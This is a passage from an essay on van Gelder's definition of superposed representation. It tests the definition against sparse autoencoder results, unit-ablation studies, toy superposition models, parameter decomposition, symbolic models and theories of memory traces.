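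Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, later tested whether the method recovers feature directions that are known in advance. They generated artificial states in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features present at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them, each with exactly 3,200 latents. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all for the most frequent features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally frequent, the best kind recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions, while another recovered 3 of the 3,200.

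A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the list of contents is right. Even a correct direction may be useless for the next step. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 experiment by Bal in which an autoencoder closely recovered the directions of 22 features. For two of them, the matching latent never activated when the feature was present, and in a poorly trained autoencoder this happened for up to 17. Removing an inactive latent changes nothing, so the analyst would record no dependence for a content that the layer does represent.

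### Removing parts

To fill in the dependence table, the analyst disables one part at a time and records which contents are damaged. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, did this to small networks to test how neuroscientists reason from brain injuries. In a double dissociation, one patient loses ability A but keeps B after an injury, and another loses B but keeps A. Neuroscientists often infer from this that different parts of the brain are responsible for the two abilities.

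Medler and colleagues trained 20 networks with 8 input units, 16 hidden units and 8 output units. The networks had to copy an eight-bit input (the rule), but flip the last three bits if the first four were all 0 or all 1 (the sub-rule). The researchers then made 16 "patients" from each network, each with a different hidden unit's activation fixed at zero. On average, removing a unit had no effect for 2.6 of the 16 units, caused about equal error rates on the rule and the sub-rule for 4.8, did more harm to the sub-rule for another 4.8, and did more harm to the rule for 3.9.

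If the rule and the sub-rule count as contents, they are at least partially superposed, since about 30 per cent of the hidden units mattered almost equally to both. The true overlap is probably larger. Medler and colleagues sorted the units by the difference between the two error rates, so they would class a unit as more important to the sub-rule if removing it caused 60 per cent errors on the sub-rule and 30 per cent on the rule, even though both depend on it. Applying van Gelder's criterion therefore requires both error rates for each unit.

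They published a fuller breakdown for networks with nine hidden units that classified four kinds of logical argument: "or" arguments, "not both" arguments, and two kinds of "if–then" argument. One "if–then" kind infers Q from "if P then Q" and P, and the other infers not-P from "if P then Q" and not-Q. The table gives the number of errors after removing each unit from a network whose units have a bell-shaped activation function, so they respond only when their total input is near a certain value.

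| Unit removed | Or | Not both | If–then, from P | If–then, from not-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 2 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 3 | 66 | 59 | 9 | 58 |
| 4 | 67 | 0 | 48 | 21 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| 6 | 0 | 192 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 | 9 |

In this dependence table from a trained network, "or" depends on six units and "not both" on four, if every non-zero entry counts. They share three of the seven units involved, so their overlap is 3/7. Across the six pairs of arguments, the overlap ranges from 0.25 to 0.71 and averages 0.47. In a second network, whose units had the usual S-shaped activation function, the same calculation gives 0.67 to 0.89, with an average of 0.81. Both networks are partially superposed at the level of the scheme, the second much more so. Medler and colleagues thought the organisation resembled coarse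 coding more than separate modules.

The result can depend on the cut-off, which is the number of errors needed to count as dependence. Unit 7 caused one error on each of two kinds of argument, which could easily be chance. If fewer than 20 errors count as none, the first network's average falls to 0.42, while the other's stays at 0.81. The cut-off makes little difference in these networks, but an analyst should try several.

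Removing one unit at a time also misses dependence when another unit can take over. Unit 5 in the table looks like a specialist in "if–then" arguments, but Medler and colleagues found that it also responded to "not both" arguments in the intact network. Removing it caused no "not both" errors, perhaps because unit 6 was enough. Removing units in pairs would expose some of these cases. Nine units make only 36 pairs, but a layer of 12,000 neurons makes about 72 million.

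Setting a unit to zero can produce the opposite error. If a unit's activation is 5 for every input, later units will have adjusted to that constant. Setting it to 0 may then damage every ability and lead the analyst to conclude that all the contents share the unit. But the unit never distinguishes one content from another, and it supports the network much as a power supply does. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs avoids this error, because the average is also 5. A unit that does vary will still show an effect.

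How much removing a neuron raises a model's error helps show whether a content is local. In a model with 70 million parameters, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that was active almost only in French text. Setting it to zero raised the model's prediction error on French by 8 per cent and hardly affected other languages. In a model a hundred times larger, removing a similar neuron raised the error by only 0.2 per cent. Both neurons seem to represent only French, though a rare second content would be easy to miss. French is probably not local in the larger model, since the model kept almost all of its ability in French without the neuron.

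The list of contents can also hide dependence. In one memorisation experiment, researchers trained a network with six hidden neurons to decide whether a first name and a last name belong to the same athlete, using eight famous athletes. They had expected a superposed solution, which they first built by hand. Each neuron in it is active for four athletes, each athlete activates three neurons, and the network accepts a pair of names only if three neurons are active. Removing any one neuron therefore makes the network reject four athletes. Each athlete depends on three neurons and shares two, one or none of them with each of the others, so the superposition is partial.

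The trained network used this method in only a couple of its neurons. The others worked in pairs, by cancellation. Each first name has a score, such as +1 for "Babe" and +2 for "Peyton", and the matching last name has the opposite score, so "Babe Ruth" adds up to 0 and "Peyton Ruth" to 1. One neuron of the pair responds to positive totals and the other to negative ones, so activity in either is evidence that the names don't match. One pair can handle any number of athletes, provided that no two share a first or last name.

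If the analyst lists only the eight athletes as contents, removing one of these neurons shows no damage. Both neurons are inactive for every correct pair, so the network still accepts all eight. The damage appears only with wrong pairs, some of which the network now accepts. The list therefore has to include what the network must reject. Tests with wrong pairs show that the two neurons serve all the athletes. The weights are not shared in this way, because each name has its own connections to the neurons.

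### One content at a time or several

High overlap between units establishes scheme-level superposition. To test for occasion-level superposition, the analyst has to present several contents together and check whether the network can still use each one.

The best-known experiments of this kind come from research on short-term memory. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) reports that recurrent networks develop local codes when they have to hold several words at once. This finding may not be general. In a 2021 doctoral thesis at Bristol, Nicolas Martin trained a similar recurrent network to handle combined inputs, and it succeeded without developing highly selective units.

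Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, tested whether networks of this kind can also recall words they were not trained on. Each word had one of ten opening consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten final consonants, giving 1,000 possible words. A recurrent network with 200 hidden units had to repeat lists of up to nine words in order. The researchers trained it on either 30 or 300 words until it could recall lists of six familiar words about half the time. The network trained on 300 words did very well on lists of new words, while the one trained on 30 failed almost completely.

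They then studied the hidden units' activity and removed units one at a time. The networks that could recall new words had localist units, which each stand for one thing. This does not settle whether the networks' representations are superposed in van Gelder's sense, because the answer depends on which contents are compared. If each localist unit stands for a letter in one position, the letters share no units, but "bat" and "bit" use four units between them and share two. The words are partially superposed, and that sharing allows the network to represent a new word.

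In *Standard feedforward neural networks with backprop cannot support cognitive superposition*, Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani (2022) trained a network with one hidden layer to link five input patterns to five output patterns, one at a time. They then presented two inputs that the network had never processed together and checked whether the output contained every active unit of both learned outputs. The network failed in every trial, activating on average only 38 per cent of the output units that should have been on. The researchers attributed this to the distributed nature of the hidden representations and the greediness of the learning algorithm.

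This is evidence against occasion-level superposition in the hidden activations, at least for contents the network learned separately. It is not evidence against superposition in the weights, which still held all five associations, since the network could produce each one from its own input. The eight-weight memory passes the test that these networks failed. Presenting both of its inputs together gives (1.5, 0.5), the exact sum of the two stored outputs. But it has no hidden layer or nonlinear function, so nothing prevents its outputs from adding up.

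In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. They varied how often the features occurred together. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four features in two pairs, giving the two features in each pair opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

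The two dimensions have no special axes, so the test result depends on whether the directions are linearly independent. The two perpendicular features need not share a part, while the opposed pairs and the pentagon must share parts whichever axes are chosen. Whether the pentagon carries several contents at once depends on which contents they are. Ignoring any threshold, if two neighbouring features are present at strength 1, the readings after the ReLU are 1.31 for each of them and 0 for the others, so the network identifies the right features but overstates them. If the two features are not neighbours, each reads only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62.

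Training rarely penalises mistakes that a network makes only when several features are present at once. If each of five features is present one time in ten, independently of the others, only about 8 per cent of inputs contain more than one. The sparsity that favours feature superposition therefore also means that the network seldom has to represent several contents together.

A more recent experiment comes closer to van Gelder's idea. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained transformers on questions that each asked for one relation of a subject, such as a person's birthplace or employer. In large enough networks, a linear map for each relation could then read the right answer from the subject's embedding almost perfectly, so one vector carried several facts at once. Changing the relation in the question made the network switch to the matching answer.

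They also replaced all the facts with new random ones, wrote these into the embeddings, and left the later neurons as they were. The network answered with substantial accuracy without retraining, so the later neurons had learned to select a fact from an embedding and had not memorised the facts. This is good evidence that single states have many contents and that the network uses them. It is weaker evidence of sharing, because a linear map for each relation would work just as well if every relation had its own block of the embedding. The analyst still has to show that the directions for different relations overlap.

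### Testing the weights

Deleting weights one by one is practical with eight weights but not with millions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025) introduced parameter decomposition, another way to find out what a set of weights has stored. The method splits a network's weights into components, each with a number for every weight in the network, so two components can occupy the same weights. Training adjusts the components so that they add up to the original weights, each is simple, and the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.

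The eight-weight memory shows how this would reveal superposition. Its weights are the sum of two components, the traces of item 1 and item 2:

```
Item 1                     Item 2
0.5  0.5  0.5  0.5         0.25  -0.25   0.25  -0.25
0.5  0.5  0.5  0.5        -0.25   0.25  -0.25   0.25
```

Removing the item 1 component changes recall of item 1 from (1, 1) to (0, 0) and leaves recall of item 2 exact. Deleting any single weight, by contrast, damages recall of both items. The two components can be removed separately although they occupy the same eight weights, so the memory is fully superposed.

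The same weights could also be split by row, with one component containing the upper row of the matrix and another the lower row. These components also add up to the original and are just as simple, but they share no weights. The requirement to use few components favors the item components, because the network needs only one of them to recall either item but would need both row components. Without that requirement, the analyst could choose whichever split gives the preferred verdict.

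Bushnaq and colleagues have since developed two versions of the method, which Shi and colleagues describe. The 2025 version splits each weight matrix into components, each the product of one column and one row, and during training it randomly weakens those that seem unimportant for an input. The 2026 version searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant components, which guards against the kind of redundancy that hid the second role of Medler's unit 5. The researchers applied it to a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters and decomposed about 28 million of them.

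About 6,500 to 7,000 components remained in use, and this number hardly changed when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the 38,912 of the main run. In this respect the method does better than the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose number of live latents kept growing. But the decomposition was incomplete. After 320 steps of searching, the researchers could still find combinations of "unimportant" components whose removal drastically changed the output. Shi and colleagues add that nobody outside the project has audited the results.

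To decide whether a network meets van Gelder's criterion, the analyst would need to take two more steps. First, the analyst should weight the overlap between components by the size of their entries, because most components of the same matrix will overlap at least slightly in nearly every weight. Each component of this kind is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so an entry is zero only where one of those vectors has a zero. Second, the analyst has to find out which contents each component serves, since the method only finds sets of weights that work together.

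### Rotated axes and untrained networks

The degree of overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline. The analyst can get one by removing random directions instead of neurons. If *u* is a direction of length 1, replacing the state *h* with *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u* removes the component of *h* along *u*. Doing this one direction at a time, for a complete set of perpendicular directions chosen at random, produces a second dependence table. In a code with one neuron per content, the overlap is 0 for neurons and usually 1 for random directions, because each content has a component along every random direction. If a real network's neurons give a much lower overlap than random directions do, the neurons are at least partly aligned with the contents. If the two results are similar, the neurons are no better a choice of parts than random directions.

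Measures of similarity between networks cannot replace this comparison. Representational similarity analysis, a common measure, records how similar a network's responses to each pair of inputs are, then correlates these similarities with those from another network. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, proved that the score depends on the inner products of the feature directions, under simplifying assumptions about the features. Rotating the axes does not change inner products, so the measure treats the code with one neuron per feature and the 45-degree code as identical, although van Gelder's criterion, applied to neurons, classifies the features as local in the first and fully superposed in the second.

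The measure also doesn't show whether two networks have the same contents. If each represents the same *n* features in *m* neurons, along independent random directions, their expected similarity is roughly *m*/(*m* + *n*). With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, that is about 0.09, even though the networks share every feature. Liu and colleagues found in simulations that two networks sharing only some features could score higher than two sharing all of them, if the second pair was more tightly compressed.

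An untrained network is the other standard of comparison, and in recent years researchers have mainly used it to check sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent from examples, then used it to judge where the latent was active. In many settings, particularly in the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. When the researchers gave each token a fresh random vector instead of its usual embedding, the scores fell nearly to chance.

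In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented abstract contents, but most latents in the later layers of the random models still responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already have the structure that autoencoders detect, and that random networks largely preserve it. If so, a list of contents from an autoencoder may describe the text as much as the network.

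Other comparisons give mixed results. In *SAEBench* (2025), autoencoders for a trained model with about a billion parameters beat those for its untrained version on most tests that use known concepts. The untrained version scored higher on one test, but its probes had started from a much lower accuracy, so the scores are hard to compare. In the 2024 chess study, autoencoders trained on a chess transformer scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board, against 0.01 for a transformer with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted changes to the model's behaviour, against 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones.

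The control is harder to run for the dependence table because an untrained network has no abilities to lose. One could leave the hidden layer at its random weights, train only the output weights, and then remove the hidden units one at a time. Random weights usually make every hidden unit respond to some extent to every kind of input, so the overlap may be high even without learning in that layer. Medler and colleagues removed units only from trained networks, so the averages of 0.47 and 0.81 from their logic problems have no such baseline. If a random hidden layer gave 0.9 on the same problems, training would have reduced the sharing of units in both networks.

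## Does meeting the criterion show anything distinctive?

Finding that a network's contents share their resources is interesting only if the criterion picks out a special class of representations. Van Gelder gave two reasons for thinking it does. One is that superposition fits the accepted examples of distributed representation. The other is that a superposed scheme cannot be symbolic or imagistic, so a mind that uses one would differ in kind from the mind that classical cognitive science describes.

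### How well the criterion fits the examples

Van Gelder claimed in 1991 that superposition covers nearly all the standard cases of distribution and excludes very many other representations. This claim holds better for weights than for patterns of activity. Most hidden layers and the calculator's register both fail the criterion if it requires one state to represent many contents at once, and both pass if it doesn't.

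A definition can sort every example correctly and still rest on an unimportant property. The importance of van Gelder's definition therefore depends largely on his more ambitious claim that superposition is incompatible with symbols.

### The argument that superposed schemes are not symbolic

Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, set out what makes a scheme symbolic. Such a scheme has a stock of basic symbols, such as the letters and connectives of logic, and rules for combining them into expressions. Each basic symbol has a physical pattern that can't be mistaken for another's. The expressions are concatenative, meaning that each one physically contains an instance of every symbol used to build it. The written formula "(P&Q)", for example, contains a P.

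Combined with the definition of superposition in his thesis, this gives an argument in four steps:

1. In a superposed scheme, one state of a resource represents several contents, and the same parts of the resource represent all of them.
2. In a symbolic scheme, a state that represents several contents contains a separate symbol for each.
3. A symbol is separate only if some part of the state belongs to it and not to the others.
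4. A fully superposed state has no such part, so it is not a symbolic expression.

The argument depends heavily on the definition of a symbol in step 2, which van Gelder defended by quoting his opponents. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who proposed that all intelligent systems manipulate physical symbols, defined symbols as physical patterns that occur as components of expressions. Fodor and Pylyshyn likewise held that a classical expression literally contains its constituents. Van Gelder inferred that the symbols must be present in the expression, and that it is not enough for some further process to be able to extract them.

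Van Gelder illustrated the difference with Gödel numbers, which encode a whole formula as one number. If "not" has the number 3 and P has the number 5, the formula "not P" gets the number 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Anyone can recover the 3 and the 5 by finding the prime factors of 1944, but the written numeral contains neither digit. As he put it, every written 5 has a flat top, and nothing in 1944 does. He called such schemes functionally compositional, meaning that reliable procedures build expressions from their constituents and take them apart again, although the expressions do not contain the constituents.

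Connectionists had already built networks of this kind. Jordan Pollack trained one to compress sequences of items into single patterns over a layer of hidden units and then unpack them in the right order. Van Gelder found nothing in those patterns that could count as an instance of an item. His slogan was that "representations of structure need not be structured representations". In his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, he likewise blames some of the resistance to his conclusion on a widespread assumption that representations share certain properties with their contents.

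*Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* presents Smolensky's method of binding letters to positions as a fully distributed way to represent symbolic structures, which makes it a good test of the argument. Let a be (1, 1), b be (1, −1), the first position (1, 1) and the second position (1, −1). The binding for a in the first position is then (1, 1, 1, 1), and for b in the second position it is (1, −1, −1, 1). The string "ab" is their sum, (2, 0, 0, 2). Both letters contribute to all four numbers, and deleting either 2 damages both letters. Yet both are easy to recover. Adding the numbers within each pair gives (2, 2), which is twice a, and subtracting them gives (2, −2), which is twice b.

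By van Gelder's definition, this string is not a symbolic expression, because no part of it is an instance of a. But his definition of concatenation lets a "part or feature" of an expression serve as the instance of a symbol, and a feature need not have a place of its own. For example, a listener can pick out each of two notes played together, even though both move the same air. If the sum and the difference count as features of the state, the string contains both letters and step 3 is false. To avoid this, van Gelder has to require that instances be parts, and it is uncertain what counts as a part in layers with no privileged basis.

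Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, sided with the symbol theorists. He defined a complex symbol as one that has other symbols as literal parts, in space or time, and maintained that on careful analysis van Gelder's and Smolensky's examples do use such symbols. But he rejected Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument. He thought they had failed to show that networks need symbols to explain why thoughts are systematically related, so that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

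Other philosophers proposed dropping the requirement of literal containment. According to Simms (2004), in *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, Murat Aydede held that syntax can be realised by concatenation, but also by Gödel numbers or the superposed patterns in networks like Pollack's. On that definition, superposed schemes can be symbolic and van Gelder's argument fails at step 2. Fodor rejected the definition, replying that a constituent that is merely recoverable has no actual effects. He and Brian McLaughlin argued that a process could respond to absent constituents only by a miracle.

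Aydede's answer was a network that David Chalmers built in 1990. It turned compressed patterns for active sentences into patterns for the corresponding passive sentences without unpacking them first. Simms thinks this can work when the task is regular enough for similar patterns to need similar treatment, but calls it guesswork rather than sensitivity to structure. Simms also objects that if a pattern's syntax depends on how the rest of the network treats it, syntax can no longer explain that treatment.

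Fodor and van Gelder therefore agree that a superposed state lacks classical constituents, but disagree about whether it could support thought. Van Gelder argued that networks have at least the raw materials for thought. Patterns built in grammatically similar ways end up close together in the space of activations, so a process that responds to position in that space can respond to structure. He admitted that connectionists had scarcely begun to devise such processes.

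The conclusion also applies to only one resource at a time. A network could store a thousand sentences in one set of weights and, given a cue, write out any of them using separate output units for each letter. Its outputs would then be ordinary symbolic expressions, even though its weights were superposed. Someone who believes in a language of thought could accept this as an account of memory and still hold that thinking operates on the outputs. Hinton and colleagues similarly described distributed representations as a way of implementing schemes such as semantic networks. Van Gelder denied that distributed networks could implement classical models, because classical explanations of a system's behaviour require symbols in its physical machinery. His argument holds only if the network never produces the symbols explicitly.

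The argument against images has the same form. Different places in a picture depict different things, while the same parts of a superposed scheme represent all the contents. A double-exposed photograph is an awkward case for this argument. If one exposure shows a house and the other a ship, the same area of film depicts both, and it is still a picture. Van Gelder could answer that the film, like a mental image, superposes only whole scenes, not the things within each one. But then a scheme can be imagistic for one set of contents and superposed for another.

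### Shared parts in symbolic models

Superposed and symbolic schemes may differ when superposition is full, but many symbolic models meet the criterion in part, as the psychologist Michael Dawson argues in the LibreTexts chapter. In connectionist models, concepts that share features count as superposed, but some models in classical psychology build concepts in the same way. In a feature-set model, a robin might be the set {feathers, wings, red breast} and a canary the set {feathers, wings, yellow}. They share two of the four features, so their overlap is 0.5, about the same as the average for the logic network whose hidden units Medler and colleagues removed one by one.

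A semantic network, in which labelled links join concepts, gives the same result. The fact that birds have wings may be stored only once, on the link between "bird" and "wings", and used for both robins and canaries, so cutting that link damages both. Dawson finds classical counterparts for coarse coding too. Its overlapping receptive fields work like the circles of a Venn diagram, where the intersection of several large sets picks out a small one. Psychologists have long explained syllogistic reasoning in such terms, and Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models extends the idea.

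One possible reply is that van Gelder requires a single state to represent many contents at once. This requirement rules out a register that holds the robin's features now and the canary's later, but not the semantic network, whose one link about wings applies to every bird at the same time.

A better reply is that the shared parts differ in what they represent. The link between "bird" and "wings" has its own content, and robins and canaries share the link because that content is true of both. In the eight-weight memory, the weight of 0.75 does not represent anything its two associations have in common. They share it only because the storage rule put both there. We could therefore call contents "superposed" only when the part they share does not represent anything they have in common.

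This amendment excludes Dawson's examples, but it also excludes cases that van Gelder wanted to include. A unit in a coarse code that responds to positions 1 to 4 has its own content, that the dot lies somewhere in that range, which is true for all four positions. The representations of chimpanzee and gorilla may also share units because both are apes. The amended criterion would still include the weights of most associative memories, but it would lose much of the coverage that van Gelder claimed as the original's chief merit.

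### Two numbers in one numeral

The amendment does not exclude every artificial case either. Here is a variation on van Gelder's numeral that he did not use. Encode a pair of whole numbers (*m*, *n*) as 2ᵐ × 3ⁿ, so that (3, 2) becomes 8 × 9 = 72. To read the pair, count how many times 2 divides the number and then how many times 3 does. Raising or lowering either number by one changes both digits of 72:

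| Pair | Numeral | Tens digit | Units digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 72 | 7 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 36 | 3 | 6 |
| (4, 2) | 144 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 1) | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| (3, 3) | 216 | 1 | 6 |

Larger changes occasionally leave a digit the same, since (7, 2) becomes 1152, which also ends in 2. Damaging the numeral gives a clearer result. If we replace either digit of 72 with any other digit, the new number is never divisible by 2 exactly three times or by 3 exactly twice. Changing either digit therefore loses both encoded numbers, so they are fully superposed. They are also superposed on a single occasion, because 72 represents the 3 and the 2 at the same moment. Neither digit stands for a component that the two contents share, so the numeral also meets the amended criterion.

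A pocket calculator can display 72, so with this code van Gelder's counterexample to the 1986 definition meets his own definition as well. Whether the code meets his definition also depends on how the machine writes the number. In an eight-bit register, 72 is 01001000. The first number of the pair is the count of zeros at the right-hand end, so it depends only on the last four bits. Since the second number depends on all eight, the overlap falls from 1 to 0.5 when we replace decimal digits with bits.

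Van Gelder would probably have accepted the numeral. He never said that only networks could have superposed representations, and in his thesis he was looking for a natural genus that would also include optical cases. He had offered Gödel numbers as an example of composition without symbols. But if numerals belong to the genus, we can infer little from membership about how a system learns or what errors it will make. The number 72 stands for (3, 2). It lies between 64, which stands for (6, 0), and 81, which stands for (0, 4), and neither of those pairs resembles (3, 2). Changing the 3 in (3, 2) to a 2 also leaves the other number readable, so the two contents don't influence each other even though they share both digits.

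### Decision trees and retraining

Connectionists often argued that their approach was distinctive because of how networks learn and generalise. Marinov (1993), in *On the spuriousness of the symbolic/subsymbolic distinction*, compared networks with symbolic learning programs, especially ID3. ID3 builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a classification. It looks for the question that best separates the training examples into their classes, divides the examples by their answers, and repeats the procedure within each group.

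Such programs were serious competitors to neural networks. *Symbolic and Neural Learning Algorithms* compared ID3 with networks on five large real-world data sets. Backpropagation classified new examples slightly more accurately overall but took much longer to train. McLaughlin and Ted Warfield surveyed other comparisons and concluded that classical pattern-recognition systems were about as accurate as networks, learned much faster and coped well with damage. Stich called it a scandal that so many connectionists ignored this work.

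In *Superpositional connectionism*, Clark conceded that fine-grained features, distributed codes and statistical learning do not make connectionism distinctive, because classical systems can have all of them. But he argued that classical systems lack superposed storage. In his view, this difference appears while a system is learning, and when it goes on to learn a new task or learns several together. We cannot expect to see it by comparing how well two trained systems do a single task.

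Clark's reply works only if decision trees are not superposed, but by the dependence test they partly are. For example, a tree can sort four animals with three questions. The first is whether the animal has feathers. If it does, the next is whether it swims, which separates ducks from hens. If it doesn't, the next is whether it purrs, which separates cats from dogs. Ducks and hens depend on the same two questions, as do cats and dogs, so these two pairs overlap fully. The other four pairs share only one of the three questions, the one about feathers, so they overlap by a third. The average overlap is 0.56, higher than the 0.47 for Medler and colleagues' first network, but the numbers are only roughly comparable because a question and a hidden unit are such different parts.

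The two systems sometimes respond differently to retraining. If the tree has to learn about geese, a program can add a question below "swims" and leave the parts for cats and dogs unchanged. When a network learns about geese, training may change weights that the network also uses for cats. But ID3 normally builds its tree from the whole set of examples, and if it starts again with geese included, it may choose different questions throughout. Clark's contrast is therefore between a network and a program that extends its old tree.

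Interference is also an imperfect sign of superposition. The eight-weight memory stores both its items across all its weights, yet it recalls them exactly when their inputs are orthogonal. A store can also lose old contents without superposing anything, as when the owner of a ten-page diary tears out the oldest page to make room. Clark's point is strongest when new learning affects similar items most, a pattern that tearing out old pages would not produce. For example, learning about geese would change how a network treats ducks more than how it treats cats.

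### Memories without separate histories

We can apply the criterion only if we can list the contents, which blended storage can make difficult. Robins (2016), in *Representing the past*, raised a closely related problem for the causal theory of memory, which C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher introduced in 1966. On this theory, a person remembers an event only if the original experience left a trace that helps produce the present representation of it. This requirement separates remembering from relearning. Someone who reads old journals may form an accurate picture of a forgotten party, but the picture comes from the journals, not from a trace of the party.

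Several defenders of the causal theory had adopted distributed traces because they thought memory science supported them. Robins argued that such traces are incompatible with the causal theory. In her example, memory is a network of event features, and a birthday party is a pattern that links "party" with "birthday", "wine" and "restaurant". Other events use the same features and change the strengths of the same links, so a work dinner soon alters the pattern. When someone later recalls wine at the birthday party, it is impossible to tell which of many parties contributed it. The traces of separate events therefore lack the separate histories that the causal theory needs to rule out relearning.

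The nodes in Robins's network have fixed meanings, as she points out, so her example is closer to Dawson's semantic network than to a hidden layer. The problem is at least as severe for weights. Apart from rounding, the storage rule gives the small memory the same eight weights when it stores a quite different pair of items. The first item pairs the input (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) with the output (1.06, 0.35), and the second pairs (0, 0.71, 0, 0.71) with (0.35, 1.06). Recall is again correct, but each of these items uses four weights that the other does not. The same weights are therefore fully superposed for one pair of items and not superposed at all for the other, and nothing in the weights indicates which pair the memory stored.

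A defender of distributed traces might say that a trace is a disposition to form a representation, and that each event leaves its own disposition. Robins replied with a dilemma. If the disposition is a set of instructions for rebuilding the event, it is hard to see why it isn't itself a representation. If it consists of connection strengths, later events will change them, and the mark of the individual event will fade.

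Sutton and O'Brien (2022), in *Distributed traces and the causal theory of constructive memory*, argue that traces can be distributed, have contents and satisfy a causal theory of memory. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, also defends the theory against critics who point out that many past experiences can shape a single trace. Both give up the idea that each trace must belong to one event.

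Much depends on whether an event has to be detectable in the store or only to have contributed to it. Suppose that fifty parties each add 0.02 to the link between "party" and "wine". Each party contributed, even though the total of 1 does not show which parties did. But if any one party had not happened, the link would be 0.98 and the person would still recall wine. A theory that requires only a contribution can count this as remembering that party, but a theory that requires the party to have been necessary for the recall cannot.

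A history of many events therefore does not guarantee the multiple contents that van Gelder's criterion requires. The link of strength 1 may represent fifty parties, or only the fact that parties usually have wine. To claim that a network superposes its memories of individual events, one has to show that it can still distinguish them, for example by recalling each from its own cue.

William Ramsey raised a more basic doubt in *Demands on a representational theory*. He thinks that classical theories need internal representations to explain cognition, but that many newer theories use the word "representation" for any internal state that affects behaviour. He compares the idea of representation in connectionist theories to the celestial spheres, which astronomers kept after Copernicus even though the spheres were no longer needed to hold the stars in place as they circled the Earth. If he is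 right about a particular network, it has no contents to list. The dependence table would still show which parts affect which abilities, but not that those parts represent anything.

### Sorting representations by their contents

In *Distributed vs. local representation*, van Gelder came to doubt his method of comparing resources, and he mentioned that the philosopher John Haugeland had looked for the essence of distributed representation elsewhere. In his essay on the subject, "Representational Genera", Haugeland asks what separates the main kinds of representation, beginning with sentences and pictures.

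Martin Roth's *Haugeland on Representational Genera* summarises Haugeland's essay. Haugeland argued that sentences and pictures differ in content, whereas the usual view is that they can have the same content and differ in how they represent it. The sentence "the Earth is round" picks out an object and one of its properties. A silhouette of the Earth against a bright background picks out neither, and represents only a pattern of light and dark from some point of view. If the Earth were transparent, the sentence could still be true but the silhouette could not be accurate. Turning one into the other takes knowledge of the world, because much of what the second represents is missing from the first. Photographing a written description does not turn it into a picture of what it describes, since the photograph only records the words.

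If distributed representation is a kind of its own in Haugeland's sense, its contents must differ in structure from those of sentences and pictures. This would undermine van Gelder's method, which compares how different codes represent the same list of contents, because on Haugeland's view codes of different kinds could not represent the same contents. For example, someone could hold that the chimpanzee pattern's resemblance to the gorilla pattern is part of its content. A local code has no such resemblance, so on this view it could not represent the same content.

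In the discussion below Roth's summary, one reader replied that the argument depends on what "content" means. If content is the thing represented, a sentence and a picture can have the same content, such as the Earth. If it is how they present that thing, their contents plainly differ. Haugeland used a third meaning, the thing as the representation shows it to be. Van Gelder's examples mostly use the ordinary meaning, and for a word, a face or a learned association, it is natural to say that a local code and a superposed one have the same content. Another reader proposed that sentences and pictures lie at the two ends of a continuum, with maps and graphs in between. Superposition also comes in degrees, but on a different scale, since a map's position between pictures and sentences doesn't determine how many contents share its parts.

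### What would single out trained networks

To distinguish trained networks from numerals and decision trees, the criterion must require more than that contents share resources. It could also require that the same operation retrieve each content, with only the input changing. In the eight-weight memory, multiplying the weights by the input retrieves either association. The transformers that held several facts about a person in one vector used a similar method, with the relation in the question selecting the fact. But 72 comes close to meeting this condition, with the divisor, 2 or 3, acting as the cue. We could exclude it by requiring that all the parts contribute at once to a weighted sum, but this is little more than a description of how networks compute.

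A condition on how contents interact does more. When a linear memory like the one with eight weights stores a new item with input *x*ₙ and output *y*ₙ, its recall of an old item with input *x*ᵢ changes by

*y*ₙ (*x*ₙ · *x*ᵢ)

The change is zero if the two inputs are orthogonal and grows as they become more alike. This explains both the useful generalisation from chimpanzees to gorillas and the harmful interference between similar items. The two numbers in 72 have no such relation. In a semantic network, a new fact about canaries affects what the network represents about robins only if someone attaches the fact to "bird". Researchers can test the condition in trained networks by teaching them something new about one content and measuring the effect on others, as Clark's reply to Marinov suggests.

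Another possible condition is that the sharing must result from training, since it might instead come from the network's architecture or from a designer. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one helps to show how much learning contributed. But ID3 also learns from examples, so this condition needs to be combined with the one on interaction.

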